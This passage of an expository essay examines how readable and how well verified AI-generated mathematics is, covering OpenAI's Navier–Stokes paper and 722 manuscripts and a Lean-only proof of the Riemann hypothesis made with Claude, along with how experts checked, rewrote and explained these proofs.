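Clutter can also be measured by how well a proof reuses its own arguments. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. Suppose a proof would take 1,000 steps with every repeated argument written out in full, but only 400 if each argument were proved once and reused, so that the available saving is 600 steps. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the available saving and Mathlib's achieved 73%. The example proof would take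 814 steps at OpenAI's rate and 562 at Mathlib's. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib. These results support the sphere-packing team's complaint about repetition with a much larger sample.

Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. He describes these claims as doing no work. They don't shorten the proofs, but a claim used only once can still help readers see how far the argument has got. He also measured proof terms, the long expressions that Lean's kernel checks, rather than the code that people read. He attributes the greater length of OpenAI's proofs mostly to automation, and a short tactic can generate a very long term that readers never see.

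### Translating Lean back into prose

A model could explain the code in ordinary language instead of making the code itself readable. In November 2025, Lean users debated a slide that said AI proofs should be "communicated in natural language text". In *Discussion*, Buzzard (2025) took this to mean something that looks like a mathematics paper, while another user wondered whether informal comments on the code would be enough.

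Lean checks neither, and it treats any two valid proofs of the same theorem as interchangeable. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the angles at B and C are equal but AB is longer than AC.
2. Mark the point D on AB for which DB equals AC.
3. The triangles DBC and ACB have two equal sides and an equal angle between them, so they are congruent.
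4. But DBC is only part of ACB, which is a contradiction.

A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its mirror image. A model could place Euclid's explanation beside that code. Both would be correct, but the explanation would not tell the reader how the code works.

Mao and colleagues translate in the other direction, from prose to Lean, but their method suggests a way to check a prose explanation of Lean code. Their system, Pistis, divides a written proof into single claims and translates each into a line of Lean code. A script checks that the claims cover the whole text, that they appear in the same order in the code, and that the code proves each cited theorem before the step that cites it. Human experts check that each piece contains only one claim and that its translation is accurate. Lean then checks the finished proof.

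If a model wrote an explanation of some Lean code, a system like Pistis could translate the explanation back into Lean claim by claim. Success would show that the explanation is a valid argument, though not that it matches the original code. That would probably be enough for most readers, who want an argument they can trust. Someone maintaining the code would also need links from each sentence to the lines it describes. In either case, a person or model still has to confirm that the sentences mean the same as the Lean claims.

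Mao and colleagues tested the result on 14 readers familiar with Lean and geometry. For each theorem, a reader saw Euclid's proof, the Pistis version and the earlier version with `euclid_finish`, without knowing which system had produced which version. Readers could also inspect the proof state at every line. They completed 127 assignments covering 30 theorems. On average, they rated Pistis 4.52 for following Euclid's steps, compared with 3.68 for the earlier version. They preferred Pistis for mathematical transparency in 63.0% of comparisons, for how well the code represented the textbook in 73.2%, and overall in 62.2%.

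This is good evidence that people who know Lean prefer code that follows a written argument step by step. But the reviewers had Euclid's proof in front of them, so the study did not test whether they could learn the argument from the code alone. The proofs were also short, and all came from elementary geometry.

Following the text closely helped find mistakes in it. Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps in the first three books of the *Elements*, including two wrong citations in the translation. One cites the theorem about bisecting an angle instead of the one about bisecting a line. A proof search that didn't have to follow the text would probably have found the right theorem without revealing the error.

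### Mathlib and AI-written libraries

Mathlib's reviewers require more than a valid proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, calls the extra work "canonization". It means turning a one-off formalization into general, reusable code that fits the rest of the library, and it can change the definitions or even the theorem. In the sphere-packing code, for example, Gauss defined the width of a cusp, a quantity in the theory of modular forms, only for certain groups of 2-by-2 integer matrices, although Mathlib already had a definition for groups of real matrices. Gauss's version was enough for its own proof but is less useful for other problems.

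Reviewers cannot do this work as fast as models produce code. In *Growing mathlib*, slides that predate those quoted at the start, Rothgang counted 230,000 theorems, 650 contributors and 26 people who could accept contributions. By his later count, there were 24% more theorems and 18% more contributors, but only two more people who could accept contributions. In February 2026, one user offered Mathlib material from a project of about 28,800 lines that a group of Claude agents had written. That user, Paris (2026), said in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization* that he was not claiming the material met the library's standards.

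One response to hard-to-read machine-written code is to keep it in a separate library. Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, asked what would be wrong with letting models develop the theory of elliptic curves that he needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, even if the proofs were ten times as long as they should be. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a "merely true" library, which would accept code regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. Tau Ceti, which hosts Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, already keeps AI-generated code apart from Mathlib.

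This arrangement could work well for someone who only wants to cite a theorem, since they do not need to understand its proof. But somebody still has to check the definitions. Two libraries may also define the same concept differently, and a theorem about one version then cannot be applied directly to the other until someone proves that the two agree. Reviewers with little time would therefore do best to start with definitions and statements, and leave long proofs until somebody needs them.

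Code that nobody reads also needs maintenance, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib can break old proofs. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive that uses AI to maintain formalized mathematics. Its more than 160 projects include some written for Lean 4.5 and others for Lean 4.33, so combining them would require much updating. Models may be well suited to this kind of repair, because Lean can immediately check whether an updated proof still works. Lean can't check canonization in the same way, because someone has to judge whether a definition is general enough or a lemma is worth keeping. Gauss reduced the sphere-packing code from a peak of 500,000 lines to 200,000, but the human team still had to edit what was left.

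## Research proofs published as papers: Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had understood Viazovska's theorem for years before Gauss formalized it, so they could learn the argument from her paper and ignore the code. When a model proves a new theorem, the paper it writes may be the only explanation of the proof. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of such papers, and many mathematicians tried to read them.

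We know about readers' experience from case reports, which include interviews, blog posts, and papers that build on the proofs. These reports can show that it is possible for experts to recover the idea of a proof from a badly written paper, but not how often this happens or how much time better writing would have saved, because nobody gave comparable readers two versions of the same proof.

### The unit distance conjecture

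In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. In a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, reached by the steps (±5, 0), (0, ±5), (±3, ±4) and (±4, ±3). At distance 65 it has 36. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance equals 1 makes these unit distances. With larger grids and well-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so a disproof needs a fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+ε) unit-distance pairs.

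An unreleased OpenAI model found such sets in May 2026. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), nine mathematicians received the counterexample, and Thomas Bloom put his name on a paper verifying it. Bloom maintains the standard list of Erdős's problems and had no reason to flatter the company. In October 2025, when OpenAI claimed a model had solved ten of the problems, he pointed out that it had only found published solutions.

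Other mathematicians could therefore read an account by people they knew about a month before anyone had a Lean proof that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results and reported that the disproof had already inspired further work. The document is 249 pages long, and every result came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A month later, OpenAI again paired a paper with Lean code, this time for a far more famous problem.

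### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the friction within the fluid) and f is an outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth it out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

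The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D say that a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed a proof of C and D, in which a fluid starts at rest and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite.

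About 10,000 agents running on an internal model found the argument in 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, far more than anyone could read, so the 166-page paper was the only practical account of their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates 132,800 hours of human work, based on an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and a guess that a research page takes 20 times as long. Even without the guessed factor, the estimate would be 6,640 hours, or more than three years for one person.

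According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, its Lean code proves that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. This answers the question, but the formal statement doesn't describe what the fluid does when the solution breaks down.

### The first two weeks

The Lean check persuaded mathematicians quickly. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the check gave them confidence in the result. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that few believed the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the code had compiled as expected and there seemed to be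 a consensus that the result was correct.

James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said that it was "not written for humans" and, as of that day, didn't teach mathematicians much. He said it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the idea feeds into other places. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly a complaint that the proof is hard to follow. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

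Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called OpenAI's paper "terribly written". He was a rival who had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He told NPR he believed OpenAI had been tipped off to their approach, but the company denies using their work. According to Quanta Magazine, he also described one of the three papers that he and Alpöge rushed out as "AI slop".

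Haste probably explains part of the poor writing, since OpenAI published three days after its agents reached a solution. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that both teams used Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable form. Without a Lean check, an unreadable paper would have convinced few people, so the teams would have had more reason to explain the proof before announcing it.

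### The idea that readers found

Almost any flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if the force can be strange enough. One can choose a velocity and a pressure, put them into the first equation, and call whatever is left over f. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) point out in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that OpenAI defines its force this way. The hard part is keeping f smooth while the velocity becomes infinite, because other terms in the equation also become infinite and have to cancel almost perfectly.

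The clearest account of how they cancel comes from two mathematicians at Fudan University. In September, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, explained the first half of the construction. In November, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explained the rest. In outline, it works as follows:

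1. **A shrinking vortex.** Fluid spirals in towards an axis, and the vortex becomes narrower, shorter and faster. By the time it is 100 times narrower, it is also almost 100 times shorter and moves slightly more than 100 times as fast. Its volume has fallen almost a millionfold and the square of its speed has risen about ten-thousandfold, so its energy has fallen almost a hundredfold. That is why the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite.
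2. **Missing momentum.** In a ring around the core, this flow does not satisfy the equations. Something has to carry extra momentum across the ring, and an outside force that did so would become infinite along with the velocity.
3. **Ripples.** The proof adds rapid ripples to the ring. Suppose the outward velocity of a ripple is a·cos x and its extra spin is b·cos x. Each averages to zero, but their product averages to ab/2. Fluid moving outwards spins a little faster than average and fluid moving inwards a little slower, so the ripples carry momentum outwards even though they cancel on average.
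4. **Corrections.** The ripples introduce smaller errors of their own. Further rounds of ripples and adjustments reduce these until the remainder vanishes faster than any power of the vortex's width. What is left is a smooth force.

The vortex and the ripples also constrain each other. Differences in speed within the vortex amplify each ripple before viscosity damps it. Ripples that behave like this can carry momentum only in certain directions, and the vortex has to be designed so that the missing momentum lies in one of them. A reader who doesn't know this will find many of the conditions in the first half of the proof arbitrary.

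Closer reading also changed the account of where the idea came from. On the first day, Quanta Magazine described the missing step as a smoother version of an "infinite cascade" of layers, a technique developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Lei and Ren write that in the cascade, each flow amplifies a finer layer of oscillations, while in OpenAI's proof the oscillations supply momentum to a vortex that is already collapsing. They relate this use of oscillations to convex integration, an established technique for building unusual fluid flows.

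### From reading to understanding

Some experts were learning from the paper within weeks. Constantin and colleagues picked out two features of the construction, the rates at which the vortex collapses and the perfect symmetry of its core about the axis. They asked whether a flow with these features could break down under a simpler force.

They considered real analytic forces, which a power series describes near every point. The values of an analytic function in one small region determine it everywhere else. If the force were analytic, the velocity would be too at each moment before the breakdown, so the symmetry of the core would have to extend through the whole region. The ripples break that symmetry, so there could be none. Constantin and colleagues prove that a symmetric flow with these rates of collapse stays smooth.

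A force of zero is analytic, so this kind of construction cannot show that a fluid breaks down without an outside force. Knowing this limit is a real gain in understanding, and it came in the same month as the complaints that OpenAI's paper taught people little. The three mathematicians specialize in fluid equations, but they say they did not verify OpenAI's proof. Their general theorem does not depend on the paper being right, but their claims about OpenAI's construction rely on the paper's description of it.

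Others tried to reproduce parts of it. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) checks whether a computer can calculate the vortex's shape on a grid, and plots the result. By late October the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported that several groups of experts largely understood the ideas. Maynard and Gómez-Serrano were therefore describing the first two weeks of a process that took about seven weeks.

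Lei and Ren's rewriting suggests that some of the difficulty came from the mathematics itself. They claim no original mathematical contribution and describe their version as readable and accessible, but its two parts run to more than 280 pages, compared with OpenAI's 166. A careful reader has to follow a great many estimates, however clear the explanation.

But they also fixed things that had made the original harder than necessary. Lei and Ren introduce a simpler model of the core to explain its shape. Part II opens with a list of everything it needs from Part I, so that somebody interested in the ripples can start there. It also simplifies the argument, for instance by working out the pressure once in each round of corrections, where OpenAI's version has intermediate steps. These changes answer Gómez-Serrano's complaints fairly directly. Lei and Ren believe other mathematicians will find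 the new version easier, but nobody has tested it on readers.

### Where the paper and the Lean code part ways

A Lean check covers the theorem and not the paper that comes with it. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code compiled while the written proof remained wrong.

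They then looked for mismatches between the written Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean code. One step in the paper solves an equation involving a smooth function F. The paper splits F into waves, labelled by pairs k of whole numbers, and divides the size of each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/|k|. It claims that a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F controls m derivatives of the solution, but the closest result in the Lean code requires a bound on m + 5.

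A reader can check the paper's version by counting powers of |k|:

- Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies each wave by up to |k|^m.
- The division contributes another factor of |k|.
- A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F makes its waves shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4).

The product is 1/|k|³, and the sum of these terms over all pairs of whole numbers is finite. Lean's version gives 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also finite. Both estimates are valid, and the difference doesn't matter here because F has as many derivatives as needed, but the paper claims slightly more than the corresponding Lean result. In a second example, about the flow of energy at large distances, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that either passage in the paper is wrong.

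Someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper should therefore check that the lemma itself appears in the code. Models can help. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the first step, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on subjects from number theory to theoretical computer science. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, which may each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

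The Navier–Stokes effort had involved thousands of agents, but this time a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly every result, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the prompt as telling the model that even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". One exception was a paper on the Riemann zeta function, which people at OpenAI edited for readability. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who proved its result would get "an instant Fields Medal".

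OpenAI presented the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that their quality varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at did better at citing other people's work.

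In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". He already knew the problem, so unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain his trouble, although the method may have been new to him. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a reply that called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Until an expert checks that result, nobody can tell whether the paper or the older model is wrong.

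A mathematician who gets stuck on a colleague's paper can ask them what a step means, but a reader of OpenAI's manuscripts has no named mathematician to ask. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) notes that OpenAI listed itself as the author of every manuscript and kept the mathematicians involved anonymous. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

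### How much of it Lean has checked

Buzzard says on Xena that around 45% of the 722 papers (about 325) came with some Lean code. In the same post he counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem came from a different one. He does not explain the difference, but several papers in a family can concern the same result, so one formalized theorem may go with more than one paper. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a third figure, saying that about 42% of the main results have a formalization. OpenAI said it would keep adding code, so the totals may have changed between counts. By all three figures, more than half of the release has not been checked by Lean.

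The roughly 38 cases mentioned earlier, in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, make up 13% of Buzzard's 290. One of them, Paper 194, claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality. The conjecture has been open since 1960. It says that multiplicity never goes down in a certain well-behaved kind of extension. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how far a shape is from being smooth at a point. For example, it is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where a curve crosses itself. The main theorem in the Lean code is not Lech's conjecture but the paper's Corollary 5.4.

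Buzzard thinks the corollary is impressive in itself, and OpenAI never said that the code proved more. His impression is that the company released the papers while some formalizations were still incomplete. But a reader who sees a famous conjecture in the title and a Lean file beside the paper could easily conclude that Lean confirmed the whole claim.

For the other 252 or so, the code appears to state the main theorem. But Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had systematically applied the tests for Lean claims described earlier to the release. He had no reason to think any of them would fail.

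### Withdrawals and corrections

OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October, the day after the release. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that outside experts found it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

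None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A Lean proof of the affected results would have exposed the error, but the withdrawals are weak statistical evidence of Lean's value. All three came from one mistake, and more than half of the papers had no code, so the mistake could easily have affected only papers without code by chance. A Lean check of the main theorem would also miss some of the problems in the 14 revised papers, such as wrong citations.

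At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without Lean code. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Nobody has reported a systematic review of the 722 papers, so the low number of withdrawals mainly reflects how few of them anyone has checked closely.

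Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how selective the release was. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company has promised workshops on the most important results and better exposition and citations in future releases.

Referees could estimate the error rate by reading a random sample. If they read 60 of the papers without Lean code and found no fatal error, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of all the papers without Lean code had a fatal error that a referee could find. They could also record how long each paper took to read and whether they could explain its main idea afterwards, which would provide the first systematic evidence on how readable these papers are.

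## A proof published only in Lean: the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was hard to read, but it gave mathematicians a starting point for understanding the proof. Ten weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released only Lean code. Within a day, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib were confident that the proof was correct, although nobody could yet explain it.

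### The hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) compares the 78,498 primes below one million with a standard estimate of about 78,627, which is 129 too high. *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) gives the estimate for the first trillion numbers as about 37.6 billion, which is off by only 38,262.

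If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimated number of primes up to x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. That allows an error of about 550 at one million and 1.1 million at one trillion. The actual errors are much smaller, but the bound also covers numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them. Conversely, proving this bound would also prove the hypothesis.

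Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and there is a standard way to extend it to every complex number except 1. The function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line in the complex plane. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of primes strays from the estimate.

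The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar sums with a repeating pattern of weights. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The zeros of this function determine how evenly the odd primes are split between those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave remainder 3.

Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the line. Many published results assume that the rest do too, and a proof turns those results into theorems. But because the conclusion surprised few people, mathematicians most wanted a proof to give them a new method.

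### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page statement on his website with 14 archives of Lean code. The code proves both the original hypothesis and the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions. HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the release, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, making the proof about a third longer than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Only one file contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

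He wrote that he was releasing only the Lean proof because a written version would be a "massive unreadable travesty". In a footnote, he added that he had tried to write one anyway and had reached more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said that this figure was a joke and apologized, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). But The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure in December.

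According to the statement, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. A non-zero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, even counting repeats. So if a polynomial of degree 12 has a triple root at each of N points, 3N is at most 12 and N is at most 4. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity puts a lower limit on the number of points.

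Derivatives detect repeated roots, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge uses a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. He says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then found the decisive step, which was to use a chain about as long as the square root of the size of the prime sum the proof has to bound.

The work took about six weeks, and by the end Claude had gone beyond what Alpöge knew. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Anyone who wanted to know whether the theorem was true had to rely on the code, because the statement is not a short written proof that experts could check and fill in.

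### A statement that Mathlib already had

The first thing to check was whether the code proves the right theorem. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe as part of a larger project on these functions. Apart from the line breaks, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
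  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib defines one there.

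The statement of Alpöge's main theorem could therefore be one word, `RiemannHypothesis`. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in his code matches Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This rules out a misplaced symbol, an extra hypothesis, or misleading notation in the statement.

Readers are in a much better position here than with Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, where they have to trust about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Other people had written, reviewed and used the definitions here before Alpöge's project began. Loeffler and Stoll used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. If the definitions had been badly wrong, that proof would probably have failed. Loeffler and Stoll's project also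 covers Dirichlet L-functions, so the generalized Riemann hypothesis can be stated with Mathlib's definitions too.

Rute had recommended this arrangement while comparator was in development, because a challenge file that imports only Mathlib gives everyone a clear target. Few research theorems suit the arrangement as well as the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few concepts to state and is famous enough that someone had already formalized its statement.

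### Checking the proof

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. According to ENTER.CO, all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 22 November, which means that Lean's kernel had accepted the proofs in them. An independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection produced an identical copy of the exported proof, a file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. The match shows that the file given to other checkers came from the published code and that the result did not depend on something unusual about one computer.

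Sutherland found that the five central theorems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and statements related to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a forgotten `sorry` or an added axiom, such as the false one that Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on.

The remaining worry was that the kernel might have a bug. Two independently developed checkers accepted the exported proof, Nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five reached a limit on computation and passed only after Sutherland raised it.

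ENTER.CO adds that formal proofs guarantee that nanoda and con-leche cannot accept a false proof. For nanoda, this claim is hard to reconcile with the bug that Ramana Kumar exploited in the summer. Any such guarantee also assumes that the logic used to prove it is consistent. The agreement among several separately written programs is more reassuring.

Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that people have since confirmed by computer some of its concrete consequences for the distribution of primes. These tests help check Mathlib as well as Alpöge's work. A statement only about counting primes doesn't mention the zeta function, so it would be difficult to derive if Mathlib had defined that function wrongly.

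On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative published a joint statement certifying both the statement and the proof of the original hypothesis. Hindustan Times quotes the Lean FRO as having "full confidence" in it. The certificate does not cover the generalized hypothesis, which is supported instead by checks like Sutherland's. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026).

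The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which gave outsiders an obvious reason to be suspicious. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. The case for the proof's correctness hardly depends on whether he is right, because people outside the company ran the checks.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers trying to read the code started a project called rh-trim to map it and make it smaller. ITHome reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established mathematics that Mathlib had never contained.

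The volunteers then tried deleting everything that the main theorems did not use. This would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and their shortened version never compiled. So most of the 17 million lines were part of the proof rather than leftovers from failed attempts, though a better proof would not have needed them.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions of the proof on 25 November. One has about 76,000 lines of code. The other, designed to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines and comes with explanations and a guide. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the researchers gave directions and suggestions.

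Sernau did not give many details of the method, but he said that it worked roughly as follows:

1. Replace definitions by what they stand for, which turns thousands of separate files into one long, flat proof.
2. Look for steps to merge or skip, including steps that were previously in different files.
3. Group what remains into definitions and lemmas again.

This finds waste that deleting unused code would miss. Suppose two files prove the same fact under different names and the main theorem uses both. Neither is unused, but once the definitions are set aside, a reader can see that one would be enough. Some parts also needed new mathematics. For example, the rewrite uses a completely different argument in place of one related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem in number theory.

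Even the final argument must have been very repetitive. If the 6.6% refers to lines, it was about 1.1 million lines long, or 15 times as long as the whole compact version. One might expect this from a model whose proofs only have to pass Lean's checks.

The rewrite also made the theorem easier to verify. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new version in one to two hours if Mathlib is already compiled. Both new versions prove the same five theorems and passed comparator and several independent checkers. This is further evidence that the original did not depend on a bug, because an exploit hidden in 17 million lines would probably not have survived such a thorough rewrite.

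Nobody knows how much shorter the proof can get. One developer, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, said he had completed about 70% of his own version in 35,000 lines when Anthropic published its proof. At that rate the full proof would take 50,000 lines, though the last 30% could well be the hardest part. His claim is also only an online comment.

### What the line counts say about difficulty

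Readers could infer almost nothing about the argument's difficulty from the size of the first version. The compact version has 76,000 lines, only slightly more than the 60,000 in Gauss's cleaned-up proof of sphere packing in eight dimensions. The two are not strictly comparable, since Gauss's code was not rewritten to be as short as possible.

The length of the compact version does not measure the proof's difficulty either. A line that cites a deep theorem in Mathlib counts the same as one that rearranges an equation, and a reader may find a single strange construction harder than thousands of lines of routine estimates. Sernau's team evidently did not think the shortest proof was the easiest to read, because its readable version is four times as long. But no mathematician had read all of either version when they came out, so it is too early to say how much the extra length helps.

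Estimates of how long a written proof would be are also unreliable. ITHome suggests that 76,000 lines might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages, but it scaled that figure down from the 250,000 pages that Alpöge had made up. According to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED he thought that mathematicians working together could get a readable proof below 10,000 pages, and possibly below 1,000.

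### Attempts to explain it

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said that no human understood it yet. Terence Tao noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to consult, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Readers of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts do not. But Alpöge himself is still learning the mathematics in the parts that Claude worked out. He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

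Rubinstein has made one of the first serious attempts to explain the proof, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version of his draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It is incomplete because several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow.

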